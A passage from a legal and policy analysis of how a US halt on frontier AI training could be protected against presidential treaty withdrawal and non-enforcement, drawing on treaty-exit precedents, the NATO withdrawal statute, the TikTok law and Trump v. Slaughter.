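Scher and colleagues reason that if one country withdrew to race, others might follow. They took their test for withdrawal from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which requires only 90 days' notice. They cite the Outer Space Treaty as a precedent for requiring a year's notice, but found no ready precedent for making a departing state give up its equipment.

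They also admit that barriers to withdrawal are hard to build. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its nuclear programme despite UN sanctions. Governments that wanted stronger barriers could install switches that let each side permanently disable the other's chips, or make chips that stop working unless several countries keep approving their use. One of the draft's authors has said that the team has no particular expertise in withdrawal terms, has little confidence in these, and expects a lot of negotiation over them.

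The equipment rule would probably be the hardest part to get through the Senate. Companies would need the same chips to run existing models, so leaving the agreement would mean shutting down much of the American AI industry. And if the United States or China refused to comply, the other could hardly enforce the rule without risking war.

Scher and colleagues expect membership to be attractive for other reasons, since members could keep using AI chips while outsiders faced export controls. That might persuade smaller countries to join, but it would matter much less to the United States and China, whose companies design their own chips.

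### Protecting a procedure instead of a ban

The best reply to the argument about error is that one of the two possible mistakes could do far more harm than the other. If a government ends an unnecessary halt a year late, the public loses a year of benefits, and some patients may die who could have been saved. Ending a necessary halt a year early could allow a company to build a system that nobody can control, and no later government could correct that mistake. One country's departure might be enough to cause this. An exit easy enough to reassure every possible member could therefore defeat the purpose of the agreement.

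This reply is less persuasive to people who think such a disaster very unlikely. The balance of risks could also change. Scher and colleagues accept that leaders may one day have to weigh the risk that a secret project succeeds during the halt against the risk of ending the halt.

A halt that is hard to break can still include conditions for ending it. The MIRI draft provides for a review conference every three years, and the United States and China could amend it at any time by agreement. The draft suggests lifting the restrictions once alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, have solved problems reliably for years. It also suggests requiring strong controls against misuse and a cautious, globally monitored development project. It leaves the details open.

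Congress would therefore have to choose between entrenching the ban itself and entrenching the procedure for lifting it. A constitutional cap with no stated end would entrench the ban, and an unamendable clause would keep it in place even after researchers had solved the safety problem. To entrench the procedure instead, a statute might let the cap rise only after an independent panel certified that developers had met published safety conditions. It could then guarantee a vote in both houses within sixty days, with no filibuster. Under this procedure, a president could not lawfully end the halt alone, and 41 senators could not prolong it by blocking a vote after the panel had certified that the conditions were met.

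Such a procedure would address the problem of error better than it would address the democratic objection. Voters in 2045 might understand the risk and want to take it anyway, and the procedure would still stand in their way. Jefferson would probably have objected to that almost as much as to a permanent ban. The procedure might make the halt easier to join, because governments would know in advance what could end it. But the United States and China would need to accept the same panel's findings, or one could resume training while the other was still bound.

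The panel would also be the obvious target for anyone who wanted to control the halt. A president could appoint members who would certify almost anything, and Sanders and Casar's pause has the same weakness. If the panel's conditions were ones no developer could meet, the ban would be permanent in practice. Staggered terms would make the panel harder to capture, and Congress could require the panel to reconsider the conditions at each three-year review.

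## Can a president withdraw from a ratified treaty without Congress?

A careful procedure for lifting a halt would do little good if a president could leave the treaty alone. The Constitution gives the Senate a vote on joining a treaty but has no rule about leaving one. Supporters of a treaty hope that a vote of 67 senators would make it harder to leave than the JCPOA, which Trump left in 2018 without asking Congress. If a president can still decide alone, Senate approval would give a halt broader political support and probably a notice period, but hardly any other legal protection against exit.

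Persuasion's *Can Congress Prevent Trump From Exiting NATO?* reports that the United States has unilaterally left more than a hundred treaties. Presidents made almost all the withdrawals of the past fifty years on their own, according to the law professor Curtis Bradley, quoted in *Trump erased the Senate's 1992 vote on a climate treaty* (Schonhardt, 2026).

Earlier presidents usually involved Congress in ending treaties, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026). In 1798 Congress passed a statute ending four treaties with France. For the next century it typically authorised or instructed the president to give notice, and presidents complied. When Congress called for ending the Oregon Territory treaty with Britain, Secretary of State James Buchanan wrote that the president had a duty "to conform". William McKinley was the first president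 to act alone, ending parts of a trade treaty with Switzerland in 1899. Ten years later, an executive branch memorandum still described joint action with Congress as the more "effective and unquestionable" method. Acting alone became normal only under Franklin Roosevelt and his successors.

### Four security treaties

A treaty halting frontier AI would resemble a defence or arms control treaty more than a trade agreement, and since 1978 presidents have withdrawn from four major security treaties without Congress's approval.

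| Treaty | Notice of withdrawal | Who objected | What the courts did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual defence treaty with Taiwan, 1954 | Jimmy Carter, December 1978 | Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress | The Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | George W. Bush, December 2001 | Representative Dennis Kucinich and 31 other House members | A district court dismissed the case |
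| Intermediate-range missile (INF) treaty, 1987 | Donald Trump, February 2019 | Senior House Democrats | No ruling |
| Open Skies Treaty, 1992 | Donald Trump, May 2020 | Senior House Democrats and several European allies | No ruling |

Carter ended the Taiwan treaty to open full diplomatic relations with the People's Republic of China. Congress had asked to be consulted before any such change, but the request was not binding. Goldwater and his colleagues sued, and a district judge agreed that Carter needed legislative approval. The appeals court reversed that decision, holding that Carter could end this particular treaty without it.

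In *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979), the Supreme Court dismissed the case without deciding who was right. Four justices, led by William Rehnquist, considered it a **political question**, one that Congress and the president must settle between themselves. They reasoned that the Constitution gave judges no rule to apply and that different treaties might call for different procedures. Lewis Powell also voted for dismissal but disagreed with this reasoning. He thought the case had come too early because Congress had taken no formal action against Carter, and that the Court would have had a duty to decide if it had. Only William Brennan would have ruled for Carter, on the narrow ground that the president alone decides which government of China to recognise. An AI treaty would not raise that issue, so even Brennan's opinion would be of little help to a president who wanted to withdraw from one.

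Representative Dennis Kucinich and 31 other House members sued over the US withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in June 2002, two days before it took effect. A federal judge dismissed the case that December, relying partly on Justice Rehnquist's reasoning in Goldwater v. Carter (1979) that treaty withdrawal is a political question the courts should not decide. He also found that the members lacked standing, because any injury was to Congress as an institution and Congress had not authorised them to sue.

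Trump's exit from the INF treaty met the least resistance from allies. Russia had deployed a missile that the treaty banned, and NATO governments supported the American decision. A president who wanted to leave an AI halt might likewise accuse China of secret training runs, and members of Congress would find it hard to object if the evidence was classified.

The Open Skies Treaty let member countries fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory. A 2019 statute required the Trump administration to tell Congress at least 120 days before notifying the other countries that the United States would withdraw. In May 2020 the administration notified them without waiting. Some members of Congress introduced text declaring that this had broken the law, but Congress never adopted it. The requirement would only have delayed Trump by four months, and he faced no legal consequences for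 ignoring it.

### The climate agreements

The Paris Agreement and the UN climate convention allow a rough comparison, since Trump gave notice to leave both but the Senate had approved only the convention.

President Obama joined the Paris Agreement in 2016 on presidential authority. The agreement lets each country set its own emissions target, and American negotiators had worked to keep its duties within what US law already allowed. Westrate recalls in *Withdrawing from the UN Climate Negotiations* that State Department lawyers had to lobby for a one-word change in the final hours because the original wording threatened American participation. Negotiators could not soften a halt this way, because a voluntary cap on training would hardly count as one.

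Trump announced in 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, but the agreement did not allow a member to give notice in its first three years and then required another year's wait. The exit took effect on 4 November 2020, the day after that year's presidential election. Joe Biden rejoined on his first day in office, and after a thirty-day wait the country became a member again on 19 February 2021, having been out for 107 days. Trump ordered a second withdrawal on the first day of his second term. The three-year period had passed, so only the one-year wait applied. The exit took effect on 27 January 2026, according to the United Nations' *C.N.71.2025.TREATIES-XXVII.7.d (Depositary Notification)* (2025).

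The first of these exits is encouraging for treaty drafters. A three-year ban on giving notice of withdrawal, followed by a one-year notice period, kept the United States in the Paris Agreement for almost the whole term of a president who wanted to leave, without help from Congress or the courts. The MIRI draft already has a one-year notice period and could add the three-year ban. The ban would protect a halt only in its first years, when its opponents would be strongest.

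The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, the older treaty on which Paris rests, was approved by the Senate without opposition in 1992. It sets up annual conferences and requires countries to report their emissions, but it sets no binding cuts. The first Trump administration stayed in it. On 7 January 2026, Trump ordered withdrawal from the convention, which no other country has left, and from 65 other international bodies and agreements. The government gave formal notice on 27 February, and the exit takes effect on 27 February 2027, according to the United Nations' *C.N.102.2026.TREATIES-XXVII.7 (Depositary Notification)* (2026).

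The United States will therefore have stayed in the convention for more than thirty years, far longer than it stayed in the Paris Agreement. Senate approval may have contributed, but the convention also required much less of the country than a halt would. The Senate's unanimous vote in 1992 did not delay Trump when he decided to leave, and he did not ask either house for permission.

Nobody appears to have sued over the withdrawal from the convention. The Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group, argued that leaving required the Senate's approval and in January was considering a lawsuit, according to Inside Climate News' *As the Trump Administration Withdraws From Climate Treaties, Legal Scholars Debate*. A plaintiff would have to show a particular injury, and Harold Koh, a Yale professor and former State Department legal adviser, told Schonhardt that this is difficult because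 climate change harms everybody. A state could point to flood damage but would struggle to link it to the withdrawal, because the convention requires no specific emissions cuts. Bradley expected judges to call the dispute a political question or rule for Trump, even if there were a suitable plaintiff.

The withdrawal has also come up in lawsuits over state climate laws. Vermont and New York passed laws in 2024 that make fossil fuel companies help pay for adapting to climate change. The Justice Department sued both states, arguing partly that the laws interfered with American participation in the convention. Westrate thinks the withdrawal defeats that argument. In the New York case, the department replied that the withdrawal strengthened it, according to E&E News' *DOJ*. A similar dispute could arise if the United States left an AI treaty and a state such as California then capped training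 runs itself.

### Where lawyers disagree

Most specialists accept that a president may withdraw from a treaty without Congress, at least when Congress has not objected in advance. The American Law Institute adopted this position in 2018, in section 313 of its *Restatement (Fourth)* of foreign relations law. On this view, a president may withdraw if international law permits it, which usually means following the treaty's exit clause, and if neither a statute nor the Senate's resolution of approval has limited withdrawal. The Senate could therefore restrict withdrawal from a halt treaty when approving it, and a president would accept that restriction by ratifying the treaty.

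The Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department unit whose opinions the rest of the executive branch treats as binding, goes further. In a 2020 opinion on the Open Skies Treaty, it concluded that only the president can decide to withdraw, and that the 120-day rule was therefore unconstitutional. The office accepted that Congress may pass laws that affect foreign policy, but said that Congress's authority "does not extend to regulating the President's decision" to use an exit clause (Power Line's *Can President Trump Withdraw from NATO* (2026) reprints the passage). Defenders of presidential power also compare withdrawing from a treaty to dismissing a senior official, which the president can often do alone even though the Senate had to confirm the appointment.

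Koh, by contrast, denies that presidents have any general power to leave international agreements on their own. He proposes a **mirror rule**, under which leaving an agreement requires the same kind of approval as joining it. Nevitt and Patel (2026) explain in *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?* that, under this rule, a president would need either two thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress to leave an Article II treaty. A president could still leave the Paris Agreement without that approval, because Obama joined it without it.

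Koh's mirror rule would protect a treaty as well as the treaty's supporters hope, and the idea behind it is old. Thomas Jefferson wrote in 1801 that only an act of the legislature could rescind a treaty, because the Constitution makes treaties, like statutes, part of the supreme law of the land. Opponents of the rule reply that this clause was meant to put treaties above state law, and that treaties differ from statutes in other ways. For example, Congress can enact a statute over a president's veto but cannot force a president to ratify a treaty. No court has adopted the rule, and one is unlikely to, because presidents have withdrawn from treaties on their own for a century.

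A court that did reach the issue would probably use Justice Robert Jackson's framework from *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), in which the Supreme Court stopped Harry Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War. Under that framework, a president's power depends on what Congress has done.

| What Congress has done | Strength of the president's position | How it applies to treaty exit |
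|---|---|---|
| Authorised the action | At its greatest | The Oregon treaty, 1846 |
| Neither authorised nor forbidden it | Uncertain, in a "zone of twilight" | The UN climate convention, 2026 |
| Forbidden it | At its "lowest ebb" | NATO, if a president left without approval |

Defenders of the climate convention could argue that the Senate's 1992 vote to approve it amounted to opposition to leaving. Nevitt and Patel doubt that a court would accept this, because the vote is old and Congress has not acted to keep the country in the convention. The same objection would weaken an AI treaty that relied on the Senate's approval alone, since a president twenty years later could argue that the vote was too old to count as opposition to withdrawal.

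When Congress has forbidden an action, the president may still take it only if the Constitution gives that power to the president alone. In 2015, for example, the Supreme Court struck down a statute about how passports record a birth in Jerusalem because it intruded on the president's exclusive power to recognise foreign states. The claim to an exclusive power over treaty withdrawal is weaker. For much of the nineteenth century, presidents took instructions from Congress on withdrawal, and the Congressional Research Service found no sign that the executive branch had claimed exclusive power before 2020. The president is clearly responsible for telling foreign governments that the United States is leaving a treaty, but it does not follow that the president alone may decide to leave.

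### Rejoining on the old Senate vote

If a president can withdraw from a treaty without Congress, a later president may also be able to rejoin it without Congress. Jean Galbraith, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, argued in 2020 that the Senate's approval of a treaty authorises the president to join it, and that withdrawing does not cancel that authorisation. The Senate's 1992 resolution on the climate convention has no expiry date and does not limit the country to one period of membership. In Just Security's *Legal and Practical Implications of the U.S. Withdrawal*, Galbraith and Sue Biniaz, a former American climate negotiator, conclude that a later president could use the resolution to rejoin unless the Senate repeals it. Membership of the convention would begin ninety days after the president filed the papers. The country could then rejoin the Paris Agreement thirty days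 after filing separate papers for it, so a president who took office in January 2029 could return the country to both by the end of May.

Oona Hathaway also thinks the case for rejoining without a new vote is very strong, and Carbon Brief's *What Trump's US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean* gives precedents for doing so. Gerald Ford's administration gave notice in 1975 that the United States would leave the International Labour Organization, and Jimmy Carter rejoined in 1980 without asking Congress. The United States has also twice left and rejoined UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency. The parallels are useful but inexact, because Congress originally authorised both memberships by joint resolution, not by a two-thirds vote of the Senate.

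Others disagree. Joanna Depledge, who studies climate negotiations at Cambridge, told Carbon Brief that because the convention needed the Senate's consent, there is now "no way back" into the climate treaties. Michael Gerrard of Columbia Law School notes that no court has tested Galbraith's theory. But if judges treat leaving a treaty as a political question, they would probably treat rejoining as one too, and a president who rejoined would face no more resistance from the courts than Trump has.

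If Galbraith's argument is right, a president could rejoin a halt treaty after a short interruption without supporters having to win 67 votes again, perhaps in a more hostile Senate. Supporters could strengthen the case for rejoining by stating in the original resolution that the Senate's consent covers any later return. Opponents could try to cancel that consent by statute, but they would need the president's signature or a veto-proof majority.

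A temporary US withdrawal would do more damage to a halt than to a climate agreement. Four years of emissions outside Paris add a little to a problem that builds up over decades, but four years of unrestricted training could produce the systems the halt was meant to prevent, and rejoining would not undo that. China might also have left in the meantime. Russia left the Open Skies Treaty in December 2021, after Trump had withdrawn the United States in November 2020 and Biden had decided in May 2021 not to return.

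### The ban on leaving NATO

In December 2023, Biden signed what appears to be the first statute to prohibit a president from withdrawing from a treaty unilaterally, according to the Congressional Research Service. Section 1250A of the defence authorisation act for 2024 forbids the president to suspend or end American membership of NATO's founding treaty unless two thirds of the senators present agree or Congress passes an act allowing it. The law also bars spending federal money on an unapproved withdrawal and requires the president to notify the foreign affairs committees at least 180 days before acting.

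The lead sponsors were Tim Kaine, a Democrat, and Marco Rubio, a Republican who had been working on such a limit since 2019. Rubio is now Trump's secretary of state and national security adviser. In the spring of 2026, after several allies declined to help with the war against Iran, he said the United States would have to re-examine its relations with NATO, according to Al-Monitor's *Can Trump pull US out of NATO* (2026). A politician who writes a restriction may not defend it after joining the executive branch, and the original supporters of a halt could likewise go on to serve a president who wanted to end it.

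On 1 April 2026, Trump said he was "absolutely" considering leaving NATO. He had not given notice by October, when senior officials said there were "no plans" to abandon the allies, so the ban in section 1250A has not faced a real test. The ban may not be why he stayed, since he also threatened to leave during his first term, before the law existed, and did not do so.

### Getting a case into court

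If a president gave notice anyway, the administration would probably ask a court to dismiss any lawsuit as a political question, citing Rehnquist's 1979 opinion. That defence has been weaker since 2012, when the Supreme Court held, in an earlier stage of the Jerusalem passport case, that deciding whether a statute is constitutional is ordinary work for judges, even when the subject is foreign policy. Powell also assumed in his opinion that formal opposition from Congress would make such a case ready for a court to decide. *The potential US withdrawal from NATO under American law*, an analysis from the Polish research institute PISM, finds a substantial possibility that a court would rule on the merits. Nevitt and Patel find this hard to imagine, even if Congress has legislated.

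Standing would be the greater obstacle. Individual members of Congress usually cannot sue over an injury to the whole institution, as Kucinich's group found. A suit has a better chance if the House or the Senate votes to bring it, because the chamber can then argue that the president has nullified its vote. The Senate's version of section 1250A would have created a process for authorising such a suit, but negotiators removed that process from the final text. Each chamber would therefore have to decide whether to sue after a president had acted, and one controlled by the president's party would be unlikely to do so.

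Private plaintiffs would have a different problem, because they would need to show that withdrawal harmed them in particular. A defence company that benefits from simplified sales to NATO members might show that leaving the alliance would cost it money. An equivalent plaintiff is harder to think of for an AI halt. A firm that supplied monitoring equipment could show lost contracts, but someone who feared that advanced AI would kill everyone would share that danger with the whole population. As Koh points out about climate change, the more people a danger threatens, the harder it is for any one of them to sue.

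Representatives Jimmy Panetta, a Democrat, and Joe Wilson, a Republican, have tried to fill some of these gaps for NATO. Their NATO Shield Act, introduced on 24 September 2026, would require the president to consult Congress within 72 hours of considering withdrawal and to explain the legal basis for it. Any action to withdraw would end after thirty days unless Congress approved it (Raufoglu, 2026, *As Russia Tests Western Alliance, US Lawmakers Push ‘NATO Shield’ Bill*). The bill would also speed up votes and court review. Like Sanders's AI bills, it will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

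The US withdrawal from the climate convention could soon test how much a chamber of Congress can do without such a law. Democrats won a landslide in the November 2026 midterms, according to Al-Monitor's *US lawmakers will go to UN climate talks in Turkey* (2026), and the new Congress meets eight weeks before the exit takes effect. A chamber under Democratic control could vote to sue. But no statute forbids this withdrawal, and Trump could veto one that did, so the chamber's lawyers would have to rely on the 1992 vote.

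### A similar clause for an AI treaty

Congress would have the best chance of restricting withdrawal when it approved the halt. Sixty-seven senators would already support the treaty, and the president who negotiated it would have good reason to sign a law protecting it. If Congress waited until a president threatened to leave, it would need a two-thirds vote in both houses to override a veto.

The clause would change a president's legal position more than the vote on the treaty would. A president who withdrew without such a clause in place would be in Justice Jackson's "zone of twilight", with recent practice on the president's side. If the clause were law, the president would be acting against a statute and could win only by arguing that the power to withdraw belongs exclusively to the president. Officials would have to defend an apparently illegal act to the public and the treaty's other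 members, whereas Trump's exit from the JCPOA did not clearly break any law.

If the clause copied section 1250A, Congress could still approve withdrawal, either by 67 votes in the Senate or by an ordinary act. A president who wanted to leave would sign that act, so this easier route would need a majority of the House and 60 senators, or 51 if the Senate had abolished the filibuster. The same majorities could repeal the clause. It would therefore protect membership of the treaty about as well as a statute protects a domestic ban on training. That ban would stay in force even after the United States left the treaty.

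A lawsuit might be useless if the courts ruled after the withdrawal took effect. The Taiwan case went through three courts in a year, and the Supreme Court ruled nineteen days before the treaty ended. The ruling on the missile-defence treaty came six months after that treaty had ended. The courts might just finish within the MIRI draft's twelve-month notice period, but almost certainly not within Finke's four months, unless a judge suspended the withdrawal while the case continued. Congress could help by authorising both chambers in advance to sue and by sending such cases to a court that must hear them quickly.

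If American courts ruled the withdrawal unlawful only after it had taken effect, the other members might still consider it valid. International law generally treats a head of state as able to give notice for the country, so China could reasonably rely on an American president's letter and resume training. A president who lost in court before the notice period ended could still revoke the notice.

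Negotiators could reduce this risk by writing the treaty so that a withdrawal notice is valid only if the country's legislature has approved it. A president who withdrew without Congress would then breach international law as well as a statute, and would fall outside the power described in section 313. The Office of Legal Counsel would also find it harder to reuse its Open Skies argument, which defended the president's freedom to use an exit that the treaty allowed. This seems a better protection than a statute alone, but China would have to accept it, and some senators might object to using a treaty to set how the American government makes decisions.

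Even a president who obeyed a ban on withdrawal could damage the agreement. James Lindsay, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *NATO Is Marking Its Seventy-Seventh Anniversary. Will It Be Its Last?* (2026), argues that Trump could cripple the alliance without leaving it, by declaring that he would not defend the allies. NATO depends on a promise that the president will act in an emergency, and Congress is much better at restraining presidents than at compelling them to act. A halt would be less exposed to this problem because it would mostly restrict what companies do. But it would also need American officials to admit inspectors, share information and prosecute violators, and a ban on withdrawal would not compel them to do so.

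## Will a later government enforce a ban that is still law?

A president who lacked the votes in Congress to repeal an AI ban could stop enforcing it, which requires no vote. Repeal would normally take a House majority and sixty senators. The ban would remain law, but the government would not inspect or charge a company that trained a model above the cap.

Presidents of both parties have declined to enforce major laws. The Affordable Care Act required large employers to offer health insurance from 2014, but Barack Obama's administration postponed the penalties without asking Congress. Federal law prohibited selling marijuana for recreation, but the Justice Department mostly left state-licensed shops alone from 2013, so by 2024 they were selling it openly in about twenty states. The shops had become a large industry, with customers and lobbyists who would have fought a president who tried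 to prosecute them. Four years without enforcement could give companies that trained models above the cap similar support, making it harder for a later president to enforce the law.

### Why courts rarely order enforcement

The Constitution requires the president to take care that the laws are faithfully executed. But no government can pursue every offence, so officials choose which cases to bring, a freedom known as **prosecutorial discretion**. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court gave regulatory agencies much the same freedom. Prisoners facing execution by lethal injection had asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the drugs because it had never approved them for that use. The agency refused, and all nine justices agreed that the prisoners could not make it act. The Court reasoned that an agency has to weigh its resources, priorities and chances of success, and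 that judges are badly placed to do this for it.

The justices allowed for exceptions. Congress can limit an agency's discretion by telling it when and how to enforce a law. The Court also left open whether judges could step in if an agency adopted a policy so extreme that it amounted to abandoning its duties. A president's announced policy that nobody would enforce an AI ban might fit that description, but the Supreme Court has never ordered enforcement on that ground.

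Someone would also need standing to sue. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), Texas and Louisiana argued that the Biden administration was arresting fewer immigrants than the law required and that this cost them money. The Court ruled 8–1 that they could not sue, relying on an older principle that no one has a legal interest in whether someone else is prosecuted. It again left open the possibility of a suit if the government had given up enforcement altogether.

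A president could also pardon people convicted under an earlier, stricter administration. Companies might benefit too, since Donald Trump pardoned the company that operated a cryptocurrency exchange in March 2025. A pardon cannot cover future crimes, but a president could promise one early in the term and grant it at the end.

### The TikTok law

The clearest recent case of non-enforcement is the TikTok law, which Congress passed in April 2024 on national security grounds. Legislators feared that the Chinese government could use the app to collect data on Americans or to influence what they saw. The House approved the measure 360–58 as part of a package, and the Senate passed it 79–18 within a foreign aid bill. The law gave TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, 270 days to sell the app's American business. If ByteDance did not sell, app stores and hosting companies that kept TikTok available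 would owe up to $5,000 per user, which for 170 million American users could in theory have reached $850 billion.

On 17 January 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law against a free-speech challenge. The ban took effect two days later, and TikTok went offline for several hours, according to Fortune (2026). Trump had promised during his campaign to save the app. On his first day in office he suspended enforcement by executive order, and he later signed four more such orders.

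| Date of order | Enforcement suspended until |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 5 April 2025 |
| 4 April 2025 | 19 June 2025 |
| 19 June 2025 | 17 September 2025 |
| 16 September 2025 | 16 December 2025 |
| 25 September 2025 | 23 January 2026 |

The TikTok law allowed one ninety-day extension, and only if the president certified to Congress that binding agreements for a sale were in place, as Net Influencer reports. It also required the Justice Department to investigate violations. The department took no public action to do so, according to OPB's *President Trump, Pam Bondi sued over sale of TikTok assets* (2026).

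Despite the first order, Apple and Google kept TikTok out of their app stores until mid-February 2025, when Attorney General Pam Bondi wrote to assure them that they would face no penalties. In its letters, her department argued that enforcing the law would interfere with the president's constitutional duties in national security and foreign affairs. It also permanently gave up any claims the government might have had against the companies over the period of the suspension. Jack Goldsmith, a former Justice Department lawyer, called the department's argument "an astounding assertion of executive power" (quoted in Center for American Progress, *The TikTok Deal Leaves Many Questions Unanswered*, 2026).

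Letters like these might protect an AI developer from the next president as well. Federal prosecutors usually have five years to bring charges, one year longer than a presidential term. The administration elected in 2036 could therefore prosecute a company that trained a banned model in 2033, unless the government had already given up its claims. It is unclear whether courts would hold a later administration to such a promise. Congress could extend the period to ten years and bar officials from waiving claims under the ban, though it could not take away the president's power to pardon.

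The TikTok dispute ended, at least commercially, on 22 January 2026, when ByteDance transferred the American business to a joint venture. The software company Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Emirati investment firm MGX together own 45 percent of it, according to Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026). Affiliates of existing ByteDance investors hold nearly a third, and ByteDance itself holds nearly a fifth.

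Trump had declared in September that the deal satisfied the law, but this is doubtful. The law prohibits any continuing "operational relationship" with ByteDance, including over the algorithm that chooses what users see. The joint venture licenses that algorithm from ByteDance, whose global TikTok business still runs advertising and e-commerce on the American app. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank that is very critical of Trump, thinks this almost certainly violates the law. It also points out that the law leaves it to the president to certify compliance and gives nobody else a way to check.

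In March 2026, two software engineers who own shares in TikTok's competitors asked a federal appeals court to declare the extensions and the sale unlawful. A former ByteDance employee, who says he lost his job because of the deal, later joined them. The government replied that they had missed the law's ninety-day deadline for suing and that shareholders cannot sue over an injury to their company. The case was still undecided in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zhaocheng Tan v. Donald Trump*.

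### How much the TikTok case says about a halt

The TikTok case suggests that a large vote may not protect a halt. Most of the legislators who had passed the law said little when Trump suspended its enforcement. The Supreme Court's ruling did not help, because the Court had decided only that Congress could pass the law. An AI ban could have the support of 79 senators, survive every challenge in court and still go unenforced.

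But the law's threat of a ban did push ByteDance to give up most of its American business, after years of resisting a sale. App stores were worried enough about the penalties to wait for written assurances. An AI company deciding whether to spend billions on an illegal training run would probably be at least as cautious, and its investors might be more so.

The sale closed a year late. A year's delay in enforcing a halt would be too long, because one company could complete a dozen training runs of 10²⁵ operations in that time, at the speed estimated earlier for a converted data centre of 10,000 chips.

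The politics of a halt would also differ from those of the TikTok ban. Many Americans used TikTok every day, and Beijing was glad to see the ban suspended. Under a halt, China would demand enforcement, and that pressure, which Trump never faced over TikTok, would give most presidents a reason to prosecute violators.

### An agency after *Trump v. Slaughter*

For ninety years, Congress protected some regulators from politics by placing them on commissions whose members the president could dismiss only for a good reason, such as neglect of duty. Such a commission for AI might have continued to enforce a halt under a president who opposed it. The Supreme Court largely ruled out that option on 29 June 2026.

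The case, *Trump v. Slaughter*, concerned Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) whom Trump had dismissed without claiming any misconduct. The Court held, six to three, that the limits on dismissing FTC commissioners were unconstitutional, and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed them. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to remove anyone who uses it. An agency enforcing a training cap would issue binding rules, decide cases internally and sue companies. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the Court counts all three as uses of executive power.

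On the same day, however, the Court upheld the limits on dismissing governors of the Federal Reserve in *Trump v. Cook*, citing the central bank's "distinct historical tradition". A new AI agency could hardly claim such a tradition. The Court did not decide whether limits on dismissal still protect members of specialised bodies such as the Tax Court, or lower-ranking officials whom agency heads appoint. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, predicted that these open questions would cause "chaos" for courts and agencies.

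The decision also weakens the idea of an independent panel to certify when a halt could safely end. Staggered terms would not protect the panel's members if a president could dismiss them all on the first day. Congress could instead put the panel in the legislative branch. Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers* quotes Roberts as writing that Congress may create independent agencies "to assist it with its functions". Such a panel could investigate, report and trigger a vote in both houses. It could not fine a company or raise the cap by itself, because the Supreme Court held in 1986 that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the law.

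Congress could also require a minimum number of commissioners, or a supermajority of them, before an agency acts, as the Congressional Research Service suggests. Suppose an AI commission has five members and needs four votes to permit a training run above the cap. A president who dismissed three of them would leave the commission unable to permit any such run, so the ban would stand. But Congress should not apply the same rule to enforcement, because a commission with too few members could not bring a case either. And with a friendly Senate, the president could replace the dismissed members with people who would vote to approve every application.

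The cabinet department that Sanders and Casar proposed would not have been independent even under the old rule, because presidents have long been free to dismiss cabinet secretaries.

### Deadlines and protected money

Congress could leave officials less discretion by writing specific duties into the ban. Federal courts can order an agency to take a particular step that a statute requires, but they won't supervise how well it does its job in general. A duty to "inspect every declared data centre every ninety days" would therefore be easier to enforce in court than a duty to "enforce the cap vigorously". Statutory orders to arrest or prosecute bind officials less than their wording suggests. In *Castle Rock v. Gonzales* (2005), the Supreme Court held that a Colorado law saying police "shall" arrest people who break restraining orders still left the police some discretion.

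Duties to publish might be the most useful. In 1998 the Supreme Court let a group of voters sue for information that they said election law entitled them to see, because going without it was itself an injury. If Congress required the AI agency to publish the computing capacity of each declared cluster and the result of each inspection, members of the public might be able to sue if it stopped publishing them. Lawfare's suit over unpublished international agreements rests on a similar duty. A court order to publish would reveal that inspections had ended, but it would not restart them. Without a clear right to sue, deadlines may have no effect, as the apparent breach of INARA in 2026 showed.

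A later government could also weaken enforcement by cutting off money for inspectors' salaries. Congress could pay them from outside the annual budget, perhaps through fees on data centres. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which polices lenders, draws its money from the Federal Reserve, and the Supreme Court upheld that arrangement in 2024. In February 2025 the bureau's acting director, whom Trump had chosen, told staff to stop most work and declined to request the next payment. Congress then cut the bureau's maximum funding by nearly half that July through reconciliation, which avoids the filibuster. Protected funding can keep money available, but an unwilling director could still refuse to spend it.

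Lawsuits over withheld money have also had mixed results. In September 2025 the Supreme Court let the administration keep withholding about $4 billion in foreign aid, because the law against withholding funds probably did not allow the recipients to sue. Early that year, the White House had ordered a broad freeze on grants and loans, then withdrew the order when it was challenged. An appeals court later lifted a judge's block on the freeze because the withdrawal had left nothing to decide, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Voids Block On OMB Funding Freeze*.

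### Letting private parties sue

Congress could bypass reluctant officials by letting private parties sue companies that break the ban. Many environmental laws already allow such suits. But the Supreme Court held in *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992) that Congress cannot give everyone a right to sue over a general failure to obey the law. The person suing must have a concrete injury of their own, which would probably again rule out people who only feared a catastrophe.

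A competitor that obeyed the cap would be a much better plaintiff, because it could show that it had lost customers to one that broke it. It would also have the money and technical knowledge to prove its case. But if every leading developer were breaking the ban, none of them would have a reason to sue.

Employees could fill that gap. Under the False Claims Act, a person who knows that a company has defrauded the government can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. The Supreme Court accepted in 2000 that the government's injury gives such people standing. Congress could offer a similar reward to an engineer who reported an illegal training run, and with fines in the billions, the reward could be very large. But the Justice Department can usually have these suits dismissed, even against the employee's wishes. A federal judge in Florida also ruled in 2024 that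 the suits are unconstitutional because private individuals should not exercise executive power, and the reasoning in *Slaughter* may help others who make that argument.

### The states and the November 2026 lawsuits

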